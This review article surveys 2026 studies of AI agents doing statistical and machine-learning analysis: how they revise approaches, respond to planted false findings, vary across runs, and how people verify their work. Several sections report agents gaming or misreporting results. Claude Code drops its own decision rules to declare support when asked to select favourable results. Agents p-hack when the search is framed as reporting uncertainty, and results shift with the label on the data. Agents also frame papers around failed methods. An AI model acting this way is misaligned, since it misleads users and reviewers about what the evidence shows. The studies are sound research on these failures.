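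MLEvolve's pivots may have gained so little because many stayed close to its existing approach. It rarely swapped in a different pretrained model. Its most typical edits changed the current model's layers, changed how long it trained, or averaged copies that started from different random seeds. It also had few chances to build on a change, since a typical branch had five versions, compared with 20 in a typical human project. After falling below its best score, it recovered 41% of the time, compared with 79% for top competitors.

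### Going back

People sometimes drop an approach and pick it up again later. Yan and colleagues counted a version as a return if it resembled an earlier version more than it resembled the previous one, and the project had moved on to something different in between. Top competitors returned on 9% of eligible versions, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the version they went back to. Codex returned once in 658 eligible versions, and MLEvolve never did in 344. At the top competitors' rate, Codex would have returned about 60 times and MLEvolve about 31.

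The difference is smaller when counted by project, because only a third of the top human trajectories included any return, compared with 14% of Codex's. MLEvolve's zero is also partly due to the counting method. A tree search goes back by starting a new branch from an earlier version, and each branch was treated as a separate trajectory, so these returns would not be counted.

Codex recovered from 89% of its setbacks, a higher rate than top competitors, but only 56% of its recoveries set a new best score, compared with 96% of the competitors' recoveries. Yan and colleagues conclude that Codex lacks a searchable record of its own history and recovers by tuning its current solution instead of returning to an earlier one.

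In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three models make 100 attempts at each of ten Kaggle competitions and 50 attempts at each of 50 tasks in writing fast code for graphics processors. The models could read only 32,000 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, so most of the history of their attempts didn't fit. In the baseline, a model saw about six recent attempts. In another version, it saw a short summary of every earlier attempt (42 on average) and could open any of them in full.

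The digests improved results for every model on both sets of tasks. On the Kaggle competitions, the gain was 7.9% for the weakest model and 1.6% for the strongest. Merging older attempts into one running summary barely improved results, so being able to look up individual attempts seems to matter. However, Tam and colleagues didn't test Codex, and better scores don't show that the models went back to abandoned approaches.

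### Adding to an ensemble

Codex devoted about 20% of its edits to ensembling, compared with 6% for people overall and 10% for those in the top 40% of the leaderboard. But 78% of Codex's ensemble edits only changed the weights of models already in the ensemble. When top competitors edited an ensemble, they most often added a new model, while MLEvolve mostly averaged copies of the same model. A checklist that recorded only whether an analyst used ensembles would have ranked Codex above the top competitors.

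In human projects, the next version was 6.4 percentage points more likely to improve when someone added or changed an ensemble member, and 5.8 points less likely when they re-weighted the ensemble. Neither pattern appeared for Codex. These are correlations, so they don't show that re-weighting is harmful. People who re-weighted more often tended to finish higher, possibly because they had built larger ensembles and had more to weight.

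The setup may have encouraged Codex to re-weight. The instructions allowed Codex to grade a submission any number of times. Changing a few weights and checking the score is quick, whereas training another model can take hours.

### Giving an agent human habits

Yan and colleagues next wrote a planning prompt of about 1,000 tokens based on what successful competitors did. They told Codex to start with a small working solution, build an ensemble within the first quarter of the time, and keep adding members. They required K-fold validation, which divides the training data into several parts and tests on each in turn, and banned testing on a single held-out part. They also warned against repeating the same kind of edit. A list of self-check questions reappeared every 30 minutes.

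The table shows the best score from each run, with two scores where the researchers ran the prompt twice. In the last column, Codex received the reminders without the planning advice.

| Competition | Better score | No prompt | Planning prompt | Reminders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Lower | 0.510 | 0.505 / 0.517 | 0.512 |
| Survival after transplant | Higher | 0.675 | 0.670 / 0.680 | 0.670 |
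| Question-and-answer quality | Higher | 0.371 | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Essay grading | Higher | 0.771 | 0.817 / 0.808 | 0.796 |
| Brain activity | Lower | 1.050 | 0.718 | 1.377 |
| Chest X-rays | Higher | 0.545 | 0.877 | 0.583 |
| Credit default | Higher | 0.023 | 0.781 | 0.022 |

Repeated runs differed by about 0.01, so Yan and colleagues count five improvements and two results within the noise. The two largest improvements were over runs without the prompt that had practically failed. Guessing scores 0.5 on the X-ray measure, and the credit-default run made only five edits. In those two cases, the prompt may have helped Codex reach a working solution more than it helped refine its strategy.

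Yan and colleagues also conclude that the reminders alone contributed nothing, but their scores don't fully support this. On three competitions, the reminders alone beat the baseline by more than the noise, though the full prompt did better still. With only one or two runs per condition, it is hard to tell how much of any single gain came from the advice.

The prompt changed some of Codex's habits more than others. Re-weighting fell about fivefold, to roughly the human level, and Codex shifted toward ensembling, as people did. Small early edits went from almost none to slightly more than top competitors made. Codex completely stopped using single held-out tests, which the prompt banned, though top competitors still had them in about a quarter of their versions. Asking for K-fold validation changed nothing, since Codex already used it at least as often as people did.

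Codex switched between kinds of work less often when the prompt told it to cycle through them. Its main kind of work changed on 2.2% of steps with the prompt and 7.1% without it. In every human group, the rate was between 13% and 14%.

### Findings that agents ignored

New findings about the data can also be a reason to revise. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents act on such findings by giving them deliberately wrong ones. They ran GPT-5 mini on nine prediction tasks with each of two scaffolds for building predictive models, AIDE and ML-Master. A scaffold is the software around a language model that writes its prompts, runs its code and selects which earlier attempts the model sees.

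The researchers inserted false findings into the material the model read as it worked. In AIDE, these findings looked like a note from an earlier attempt, describing how unbalanced the target variable was and which columns were strongly correlated. An agent that trusted the note should have chosen worse variables and scored lower.

The scores did not change consistently. ML-Master scored slightly better with the false findings on eight of the nine tasks, though the differences were not statistically significant. According to GPT-5, which read the logs, AIDE acknowledged the findings in 21% of cases, and they influenced its choice of variables in only about 5%.

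Ignoring false findings is the right outcome, so the test would be more informative if the agents had checked the findings before rejecting them. They apparently didn't, because GPT-5 found no exploratory analysis in any of the ordinary runs. But the false note may have been easy to dismiss, since the published example mentions columns such as "duration" and "previous", which would make no sense in a task about wine quality. Au and colleagues also didn't test whether agents would use correct findings.

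The agents' instructions are another explanation. AIDE and ML-Master work in three phases (drafting, improving and debugging), and the prompts for all three prohibited exploratory analysis. Au and colleagues suspected that lifting this restriction wouldn't help, but they tested this by inserting findings, not by removing the instruction. In the minimum-wage study by Gunsilius and colleagues, where the prompt invited exploration, a newer model spent most of its early steps inspecting the data. The models and tasks were different, but clearly not all language models skip exploration.

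### Is the model or the scaffold responsible?

Codex and MLEvolve provide good evidence that the scaffold affects how much a model pivots. Both ran GPT-5.4 mini with the same task prompt and time limit, yet one pivoted far less than people and the other far more. AIDE's design also favors small revisions, because it prompts the model to make a single change each time it improves a working solution.

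Au and colleagues also improved results a lot without changing the model. In both of their scaffolds, branches of the search didn't share information about errors already solved, so agents kept running into the same bugs. A shared list of known bugs and fixes raised AIDE's gold medals from 22 to 38 in 90 runs and eliminated all 17 of its failed runs. Repeated encounters with known bugs fell from 46% of attempts to 7.8%.

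A change that helps one scaffold can hurt another. Au and colleagues encouraged agents to spend more effort tuning their models' settings, which helped AIDE on most tasks but sometimes made ML-Master worse. The advice led ML-Master toward code that crashed because of incompatible software versions. Its memory recorded that the code had failed but not why, so ML-Master tried variations of the same code and, in one run, hit the same error 12 times in a row.

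Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied more than 25,000 agent runs on scientific tasks, such as identifying unknown chemicals. Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the recorded runs, and revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26%. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success, and the scaffold for only 1.5%.

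However, the comparison included only two generic scaffolds, which differ mainly in how the model reasons and calls its tools. The choice of scaffold can't explain much of the variation when the two are so similar. The three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, differed much more from one another.

The experiment by Tam and colleagues allows a more direct comparison because it varied both the model and the scaffold's memory. On their Kaggle scale, where 100 is the gold-medal threshold, gpt-oss-120b scored 70.5 with the basic memory and 76.1 with the digests. Replacing it with GPT-6-Sol, a much stronger model, raised the score with the basic memory to 93.2. Changing the model affected the score more, but that doesn't show whether the model or the scaffold shapes the habits, because a strong model may still never look at the data if its scaffold forbids exploration.

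### Stronger models and other kinds of project

GPT-5.4 mini is a small model, so the results from Yan and colleagues may understate what either scaffold can do. *MLEvolve* (2026), the paper that introduced the agent, reports medals on 65.3% of 75 Kaggle tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the medal rate doesn't measure whether the agent's pivots became more useful. How agents revise their work can also vary widely. In a one-hour demonstration with Claude Code and another small model, 36% of the edits were exploratory, compared with 8% for top competitors.

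Stronger models still sometimes give up on a problem too early. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to carry out follow-up studies that scientists had proposed for 15 papers. The agents had no time limit, and the software restarted them up to five times if their work was incomplete. The researchers read 64 of the trajectories. In 34, the agent recognized that it had missed a requirement, but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of trying to fix the problem.

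In one case, GPT-5.6-Sol developed a method that beat the baseline on part of the data but lost to it on the full dataset. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that it had also missed its efficiency target and done worse on all three new materials. It then wrote the paper around those results. The agent remembered its failures, so a better memory alone wouldn't have solved the problem. More time might not have helped either, since Lee and colleagues found no link between how long a given agent worked and how many requirements it met. No people attempted these studies, and a researcher might also have stopped at that point.

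The human data in the Kaggle comparison has limits too. Public notebooks leave out private experiments. People also had more time to read, think and return to an old idea, because each human project had to span at least three days to enter the collection, while the agents had 12 hours. Yan and colleagues therefore treat the human trajectories as a picture of public practice, not as a controlled comparison or a standard of ideal work.

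Prediction contests also reward revision in a way that hypothesis tests don't. A competitor can try a new model, keep it if the score on held-out data improves, and discard it otherwise. An analyst asking whether immigration reduces support for social policy has no such score. If the analyst keeps changing the specification until the result looks convincing, the revisions can create a false finding. Suppose there is no real effect and an analyst tries ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one significant result is

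$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

Specifications that use the same data are usually correlated, so the chance of at least one false positive is often lower than it would be for independent tests, but it is still above 5%. A habit of changing approach that helps in a contest can therefore make a hypothesis test less reliable, unless the analyst reports the earlier attempts.

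## How far do a model's conclusions depend on the run and on the wording of the request?

An agent can give different answers to the same request on different runs, so someone who dislikes its conclusions may only need to run the request again, without changing the specification. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next piece of text from a range of likely ones. Two runs can therefore differ in an early choice, such as which covariates to include, and every later step builds on that difference.

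Bertran and colleagues studied this with 4,946 runs on three questions. One was the soccer question. Another was whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, using data from a randomized experiment. The third was whether people who watch more television news choose political labels for themselves that match their policy views more closely, using data from US election surveys. All runs on the same question had the same estimand.

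On the television question, the runs' estimates ranged from negative to positive, even among runs that had passed an automated audit. The runs differed in how many covariates they included, which regression method they used, and how they calculated standard errors and combined surveys from different years. The published range seems to pool five different prompts and four models (two from the Claude 4.5 family and two from Qwen3, all since replaced). Repeating one prompt with one model would probably give a narrower range.

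An agent can reach different conclusions even when the prompt is repeated word for word. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave each agent the immigration question 20 times, 2 of Claude Code's 20 runs and 3 of Codex's 20 supported the hypothesis. Someone who runs either agent once will occasionally get the minority result, with no sign that most other runs would reach a different conclusion.

Bertran and colleagues used the five prompts to test the effect of wording. The standard prompt asked for a rigorous analysis. A skeptical version added that the hypothesis was probably false, and an enthusiastic version added that it was true and that a journal manuscript depended on the analysis. The other two asked for confirmation, telling agents to search exhaustively for the specification that most favored the hypothesis and to present it as the main result. The stronger of these also told agents that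 the user didn't care how they did it.

With this strongest prompt, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher than with the skeptical prompt on the television question, and 66 points higher on the programming question. Much of this gap arose because the agents followed an explicit order about what to find. The skeptical and enthusiastic prompts, which told the agents what to believe, led to only modestly different support rates, and their p-values were close to those from the standard prompt.

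### Same estimates, different verdicts

Bertran and colleagues mostly report how often runs supported a hypothesis, which doesn't show whether a prompt changed the estimates or only the verdicts. Alizadeh and colleagues separated the two by rerunning the immigration question with two new prompts, 20 times per agent.

The first prompt told the agent it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and therefore favored tougher immigration laws. This barely affected the results. The average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance. The agents seemed to change their methods. Claude Code included more countries, and Codex more often controlled for fixed differences between countries and years, but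 no single change was statistically detectable.

The table compares the neutral prompt with a second prompt that asked the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

| Agent and measure | Neutral prompt | Request to select |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, estimates significantly negative | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Claude Code, runs supporting the hypothesis | 10% | 90% |
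| Codex, estimates significantly negative | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Codex, runs supporting the hypothesis | 15% | 25% |

Claude Code's estimates changed little between the two prompts, and their confidence intervals overlapped, but its verdicts almost completely reversed. The reversal did not reflect a similar change in the evidence, and a comparison of the estimates alone would miss it.

Codex resisted the request much better. Its share of significantly positive estimates, which contradict the hypothesis, fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the request did not steer Codex's specifications. But an agent looking for support for the hypothesis would also produce fewer contrary results, so the request may have had some influence.

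### Why did Claude Code's verdicts change?

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal to missing decision rules. A decision rule states in advance which results would count as support, such as significantly negative coefficients for at least four of the six outcomes. Claude Code's plans had no explicit rule in 9 of 20 runs with the neutral prompt and in 12 with the request to select. At least 10 of those 12 runs ended in support. Claude Code wrote the plans before any analysis, so disappointing results shouldn't explain the missing rules.

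However, the request to select led to only three more plans without a rule than the neutral prompt, which can't explain 16 more verdicts of support. With the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule supported the hypothesis. With the request to select, at least six of the eight runs with a rule supported it, so having a rule did little to prevent a verdict of support under that request. A missing rule isn't enough to change the verdict either, since Codex's neutral plans contained no explicit rules and only three of those runs ended in support.

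More likely, Claude Code stopped applying the rules it had written. The number of its conclusions quoting a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2. In three runs, it openly loosened the standard. In one of these, it treated 16 of 18 effects pointing in the predicted direction as support, whether or not they were significant. The 18 estimates came from overlapping data, so they would tend to point the same way even by chance, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

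The request asked for results that matched the hypothesis, so the model was partly following instructions when it concluded that the hypothesis was supported. Anyone who later reads that conclusion without seeing the request could be misled.

A model can also change its claims when it does no analysis. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a language model fixed summaries of statistical results and asked what the results showed. They combined four kinds of result with four styles of request and collected 30 responses for each combination. The table shows how often the model's main claim differed from the correct interpretation.

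| Results in the summary | Neutral | "Be honest" | "Find significance" | "Be brutally critical" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Apparent effect due to another variable | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, adequate sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, sample too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The harsh request made the model doubt a real effect, for example by objecting to the sample size. The 100% figure reflects overconfidence rather than a tendency to tell the user what they wanted to hear. The user wanted good news, but most of these responses described the result as a credible finding of no effect, when the sample was too small to show whether there was one.

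These percentages are rough, because another language model judged the responses and was not always consistent. When the results showed a real effect and the request was harsh, the judge marked 97% of responses as making a different claim and 100% as changing only the tone, although no response should get both labels.

### Do people's beliefs affect their analyses?

The organizers of the immigration project recorded the analysts' views on immigration before the analysis. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalyzed the project in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* and found that these views were linked to the teams' specifications and results. According to Alizadeh and colleagues' summary, teams that opposed immigration tended to use the share of residents born abroad, fewer countries and a single outcome. Teams that favored immigration more often used yearly migration, more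 countries and a combined score, or a multilevel model.

Alizadeh and colleagues compared the third of teams most opposed to immigration with the middle third, 24 teams in each. The average estimate was −0.013 standard deviations for the most opposed teams and −0.001 for the middle group, and 28% and 25% of their estimates, respectively, were significantly negative. Two teams in each group gave a verdict of support. The teams' views were therefore associated with a small difference in estimates and no difference in verdicts. The request to select, by contrast, changed Claude Code's verdicts much more than its estimates.

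Nobody asked the human teams to select favorable results, so we don't know whether they would have kept to their verdicts under the same pressure. The human comparison is also only a correlation, because researchers who hold different views on immigration may also differ in training or discipline, while the agents differed only in their prompts. The link is compatible with the original finding that the teams' decisions, expertise and beliefs explained little of the variance, since a real difference between two group averages can be small compared with the differences within each group.

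### When a stated belief does change the results

Some agents do respond to a stated belief. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, one of two opposing beliefs about each of four questions: how immigration affects support for welfare, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how gut bacteria affect body weight. They told all the agents to analyze the data rigorously and told none to find a particular result.

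On all four questions, the agents' results leaned toward their assigned beliefs. On immigration, the average gap between the two groups of agents was 0.020, about 72% of the 0.028 gap between human teams with opposing views. A gap of 0.008 remained even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection to people's attitudes.

Their design gave a belief far more chances to influence the result. Each agent fitted ten specifications and used the results to choose the next ten. After ten rounds, it picked one of its 100 specifications to report. The gap was close to zero in the first round, grew as the agents searched, and grew again when they chose which specification to report.

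The logs show how an agent's belief could affect its conclusion without any obviously bad step in the analysis. Two agents with opposite beliefs about immigration ran almost the same simple regression and got mostly negative estimates. The agent with the anti-immigration belief noted that immigration was associated with less support for welfare. The agent with the pro-immigration belief noted that differences between countries might be distorting the result and decided to control for them. Either response would be reasonable on its own, but an agent that looks for flaws only in results that contradict its belief will drift toward conclusions that support it.

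Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had much less freedom to vary their analysis, because they had to follow a plan written in advance, analyze all six outcomes and avoid tuning the results. The researchers also averaged the estimates across all the specifications, which would hide much of the effect of choosing among them. Miao and colleagues instead compared the one result that each agent chose to report.

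The model matters as well as the design, because newer models respond differently to the same prompts. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with a corrected version of the data. With Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents with the anti-immigration belief found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 with the pro-immigration belief found a significant positive one. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its belief.

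Alizadeh and colleagues tested Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are older than Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, so it isn't clear how much of the stability they found came from the models and how much from planning in advance. The rerun also covered only one of the four questions.

### The model's own expectations

Even if the user states no belief, a model may have expectations about the subject. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested this by giving agents identical numbers under different labels. One task used 20,000 invented health records in which an exposure, labelled alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "X", increased the risk of throat cancer. When asked beforehand, all four models ranked alcohol as the most likely cause and vaccination as the least likely.

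The correct analysis gave an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9. The data also included follow-up visits and medication use, both recorded after the exposure. Adjusting for them is a mistake when estimating the total effect, because the exposure may have caused some of the visits and medication use, so the adjustment can remove part of that effect. In these data, adjusting for them made the exposure look safer.

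Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 consistently concluded that the exposure was harmful when it was labeled alcohol, but not when it was labeled vaccination. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same conclusion under both labels. Yang found similar patterns in two other tasks. Agents estimated more election manipulation when the same data supposedly came from Venezuela rather than the United States, and they rated an attacker's chances higher when the conflict was between Turkey and Cyprus rather than China and Taiwan. Agents made 1,800 runs across the three tasks.

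Using prior knowledge can be reasonable, since a careful analyst should want stronger evidence for a surprising claim than for a familiar one. Yang therefore built a second version of the medical data, in which the exposure was harmless and the same mistaken adjustment made it look dangerous. The table shows how often each agent's preferred specification included the mistake.

| Agent | Harmful exposure, labeled alcohol | Harmful exposure, labeled vaccination | Harmless exposure, labeled alcohol | Harmless exposure, labeled vaccination |
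|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GLM made the mistake more often for vaccination than for alcohol when it hid a harm, and more often for alcohol when it made a harmless exposure look harmful. Motivated reasoning, in which an agent applies different standards to evidence depending on whether the result is welcome, would produce this pattern. A belief that vaccination records call for a different adjustment would lead an agent to make that adjustment whichever way the result moved. The evidence is weaker for Claude, which never preferred the mistaken specification when the exposure was harmless. But when the exposure was harmful, Claude ran an average of 4.5 further commands after first fitting the correct specification if the label was vaccination,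 compared with 1.1 if it was alcohol.

No people did these tasks, so the study can't show whether agents rely on their expectations more than human analysts do. The models it tested are also older than the two that ignored assigned beliefs in Gunsilius and colleagues' rerun. But an agent that ignores a belief the user assigns might still act on its own expectations.

Clearer instructions reduced the gap between GLM-5.2's results for alcohol and vaccination but did not close it. With the original request, the model found harm in 100% of the alcohol runs and 12% of the vaccination runs, a gap of 88 percentage points. The gap fell to 72 points when Yang specified that the agent should estimate the total causal effect, and to 54 points when Yang also pointed out that the visits and medication came after the exposure. This last request practically ruled out the mistaken adjustment, but the agent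 still found harm in fewer than half of the vaccination runs. Yang reports this test only for GLM-5.2, which had shown a large gap to begin with.

Detailed instructions seem to work better when they cover the whole analysis. Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's written specification from the soccer project and let them depart from it where they saw a reason. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. The test used only one specification, and other published methods may leave more choices open.

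### Asking for a compelling finding

A request can also push an agent toward statistically significant results without naming a conclusion. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher and colleagues, 2026) tested the two agents for p-hacking, which means trying specifications until one gives a p-value below 0.05. The tests used data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda's summary, both agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. But when the researchers described the same search as a way to report uncertainty, the agents searched through specifications systematically. Their estimates were more inflated when the study's design left more choices open.

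Gunsilius and colleagues made a milder, more ordinary request. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study, and told them to explain their choice and discuss the result's exploratory nature. The data came from an invented experiment in which 2,000 people did or did not join an employment program. The program had no effect on anything, so an analyst who chose one test in advance would find a significant effect about 5% of the time.

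Four agents reported a significant result at rates ranging from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for GPT-6-Luna. The rate for GPT-6.1-Sol was 88%, so the problem persists in recent models.

The number of available outcomes explains much of this. The data contained nine outcomes, each measured at two times, which makes 18 in total. For 18 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

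$$1 - 0.95^{18} \approx 60\%$$

Opus 5.5's rate is therefore about what an agent would get by testing every outcome once and reporting the best result. By the same calculation, reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests. An agent can run more tests by trying subgroups and different covariates, both of which the instructions left open.

Real data gave similar results. Gunsilius and colleagues took data from three published economics experiments and either shuffled who had received the treatment or added a treatment that never took place. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of the 102 resulting datasets.

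The agents' programs were sound. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's finished programs on new simulated data with no effects, they found a significant result only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about as often as they should. The false positives came from the choice of analysis, so a reviewer who checked the code line by line could find nothing wrong. Some agents tried to correct for having run several tests, but this didn't solve the problem because the set of tests they corrected for also depended on what they had seen in the data.

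Searching can do little harm when there is a large real effect to find. When the program really raised employment by 9.6 percentage points, GPT-6-Luna reported an outcome with no true effect in only 1 of 99 datasets. When the increase was 6.2 points, it did so in 12 of 99. The result it chose was significant every time, so significance alone couldn't distinguish real findings from false ones.

An agent can also select results while describing its work as restrained. In another test, a researcher at a fictional pro-immigration think tank asked GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding in the immigration data. The agent tested six outcomes, got negative estimates for all of them, and led with unemployment support because that estimate was the clearest. It described the remaining regressions in its notes as a "breadth check". It ignored the client's politics, and 13 of 20 reruns led with the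 same negative finding, compared with 11 of 20 when the client opposed immigration.

But the agent's choice of analysis did depend on the strength of the result. The researchers reran the agent on random subsets of the countries. It chose the same analysis in 79 of the 500 subsets where that analysis gave a p-value at least as low as the original, and in 32 of the 500 where the p-value was higher. They used this difference to correct the reported p-value.

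No human analysts received these requests, but a researcher asked for one compelling finding would probably look for a significant result too. The agents also differed in how they responded. When asked for the most statistically compelling result in the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favorable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently kept to one specification.

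## How well can people verify an analysis that a model wrote?

Someone checking a model's finished analysis can look for mistakes in its explanation and code, or in the data. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) observed where people look first. They recruited 22 people at a software company who analyzed data in their work, many of them program managers and engineers. Each reviewed one to four analyses by Code Interpreter, an early OpenAI tool that wrote and ran code on a user's files. The analysts could read the AI's explanation and code and open the original data, the intermediate tables and the results, but they could not ask the AI follow-up questions.

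The ten tasks were short questions about datasets, such as which hotels had fallen in a ranking. Eight of the ten analyses contained real errors made by the AI tool. In 41 of the 52 reviews, the analyst began with the procedure, asking what the tool had done rather than whether the data made sense. On 31 occasions, an analyst noticed a possible problem that they could not confirm right away. In 17 of these cases, they next focused on the data, including 13 in which they had been following the procedure until then.

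In most reviews, analysts had already opened the data tables while they followed the procedure, for example to see what a filter had done. But the AI's steps largely determined what they looked at.

In 18 reviews, the analyst noticed no issue, although only 13 reviews involved a correct analysis. Analysts therefore noticed nothing wrong in at least five reviews of flawed analyses, even though they knew the AI might be wrong and had just practiced on an example with an error.

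### Why a missing step is hard to see

It makes sense for a reviewer to start with the procedure, which shows what the AI did, but this can reveal only certain kinds of mistake. The reviewer can check each step the AI took, but the procedure doesn't show the steps the AI skipped, and the steps it does show may all be correct. For example, code that averages an income column looks the same whether or not anyone has checked the column for missing-value codes such as 999,996.

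To notice the omission, the reviewer needs to compare the procedure with either a list of the steps they expected, drawn up independently of the AI's account, or the data, where the effects of the missing step may be visible.

In one task, the AI had to find the five top-rated Nivea products in a store's catalog. It missed the products listed under a second brand name, Nivea Men. A filter for the brand "Nivea" would look right to someone reading the code. One analyst discovered the second brand in the data tables. Another noticed the omission while following the procedure with the tables open, then filtered the original data to confirm it.

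Some analysts did find errors by reading the steps. Two noticed from the AI's explanation that it had filtered a table of flights in the wrong order. This is consistent with the argument, because the faulty step was visible.

A question about the cheapest time of day to fly to Chennai is a harder test because the error was an omission. The AI compared the lowest single fare at each time of day, when it should have averaged the fares first. An analyst found the missing step by inspecting the procedure, but they had already worked out the steps for themselves, so they had the independent list needed to spot an omission.

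An AI sometimes mentions a problem in its explanation and then does nothing about it in the code, and a reviewer could find this kind of omission just by comparing the two. On a question about which films had earned the best return, the AI mentioned unusable budget figures but did not exclude them. Without guidance, the newer models that Zhang and Coston tested mentioned the effects of past decisions but did nothing about them in the code in 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of job-training responses. This comparison can't help when the AI never mentions the problem.

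Reviewers also need to form their expectations independently of the AI's work. In one task, the question was how many items bought in November had been returned, and the AI counted units instead of distinct products. An analyst looked through the original data but used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, then accepted the result when it matched. Another analyst was skeptical of an incorrect result about flights until they compared it with the AI's explanation and code, which persuaded them that it was more or less correct.

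Even an independent list can have the same gap as the AI's procedure. One analyst felt reassured because the AI had taken the steps they would have taken. That agreement is good evidence only if the analyst would have remembered any check the AI left out. The professionals who overlooked the canceled flights in the exercise by Zhao and colleagues might well have approved an AI analysis that deleted the same rows.

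A colleague's report can omit a check just as easily as a model's. Gu and colleagues did not ask anyone to review a human-written analysis, though they cite earlier research in which some data scientists trusted colleagues' work enough to overlook the code. Their tasks were simpler than most of the analyses described so far. They mainly involved filtering, grouping and counting, with no statistical assumptions to test, so a reviewer of a full statistical analysis would have to consider many more possible omissions.

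### When the user doesn't understand the analysis

People who work with an agent from the start might know its analysis better than a reviewer who sees only the finished version. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals at a technology company, including data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. Each had 30 minutes to use a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The task came from a real hiring assessment for data scientists.

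The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so the participants needed a stand-in for leaving. If they only gave the agent the instructions, it tended to build the stand-in from the same columns that it then used to make predictions. To take an invented example, it might label everyone who attends fewer than five meetings a week as a leaver. A predictive model given the number of meetings can reproduce that label almost perfectly without learning anything about who leaves. This mistake, called label leakage, gave the agent's models an accuracy of 0.90 or more.

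Of the 15 notebooks that presented a trained model, 11 had this circularity. None of the novices recognized it in their own notebook, and only two of the eight experts did. Four of the seven experts who had a model could explain which variables it used, compared with one of ten novices.

A missing list can't fully explain these results, because the instructions told everyone about the main difficulty. Afterwards, three experts and five novices still could not say correctly whether the data recorded who had left. Expertise helped on average, but three experts scored zero on the test of understanding. One of the least involved experts handed the work to three subagents, chose not to look at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

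The participants who understood their analysis best finished less of it. Their notebooks were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for those with low understanding. One expert data scientist had a perfect score for understanding but a notebook only 12.5% complete, while two designers completed their notebooks and scored zero for understanding. More time might have reduced this trade-off, since the original assessment allowed several days. The sample is small, and the participants rated their own expertise.

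A user's confidence is weak evidence that an analysis is sound. People who had more trust in AI before the session tended to be more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but graders did not find their notebooks more complete or more valid.

### The time that checking takes

Careful checking can use up the time that an agent saves. In Wang and colleagues' study of office tasks, people who handed whole tasks to AI worked 17.7% slower than people who worked without it, partly because they had to check and repair its output. Those who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster.

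This is likely because a person who delegates one step has done the work on either side of it. They know what goes in and roughly what should come out, so they can check the result quickly. Someone who delegates the whole task has to reconstruct that knowledge from the agent's output. One participant Ma and colleagues observed said that a lot of code generated at once was hard to follow and even harder to fix.

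The time differences are uncertain because only about a quarter of the 48 workflows that Wang and colleagues recorded involved AI, and the freelancers chose how to use it. They may have handed over whole tasks because they found them difficult, and that difficulty would also have slowed them down. Agents have improved since then, which leaves users less to repair, but users still have to check whether anything needs repairing.

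### Experts tend to follow the agent's choices

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment that tested the common view that when experts work with agents, the agent writes the code and the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, who report the experiment in full in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of cause and effect, to analyze data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative offered its members an advisory program, and the analysts had to recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it.

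They worked with Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, and faced four forks on the way to the recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Decision | Option | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per operating cost |
| Comparison method | Difference-in-differences | Adjusted comparison of levels |
| Farms covered | All member farms | Enrolled farms only |
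| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by their production |

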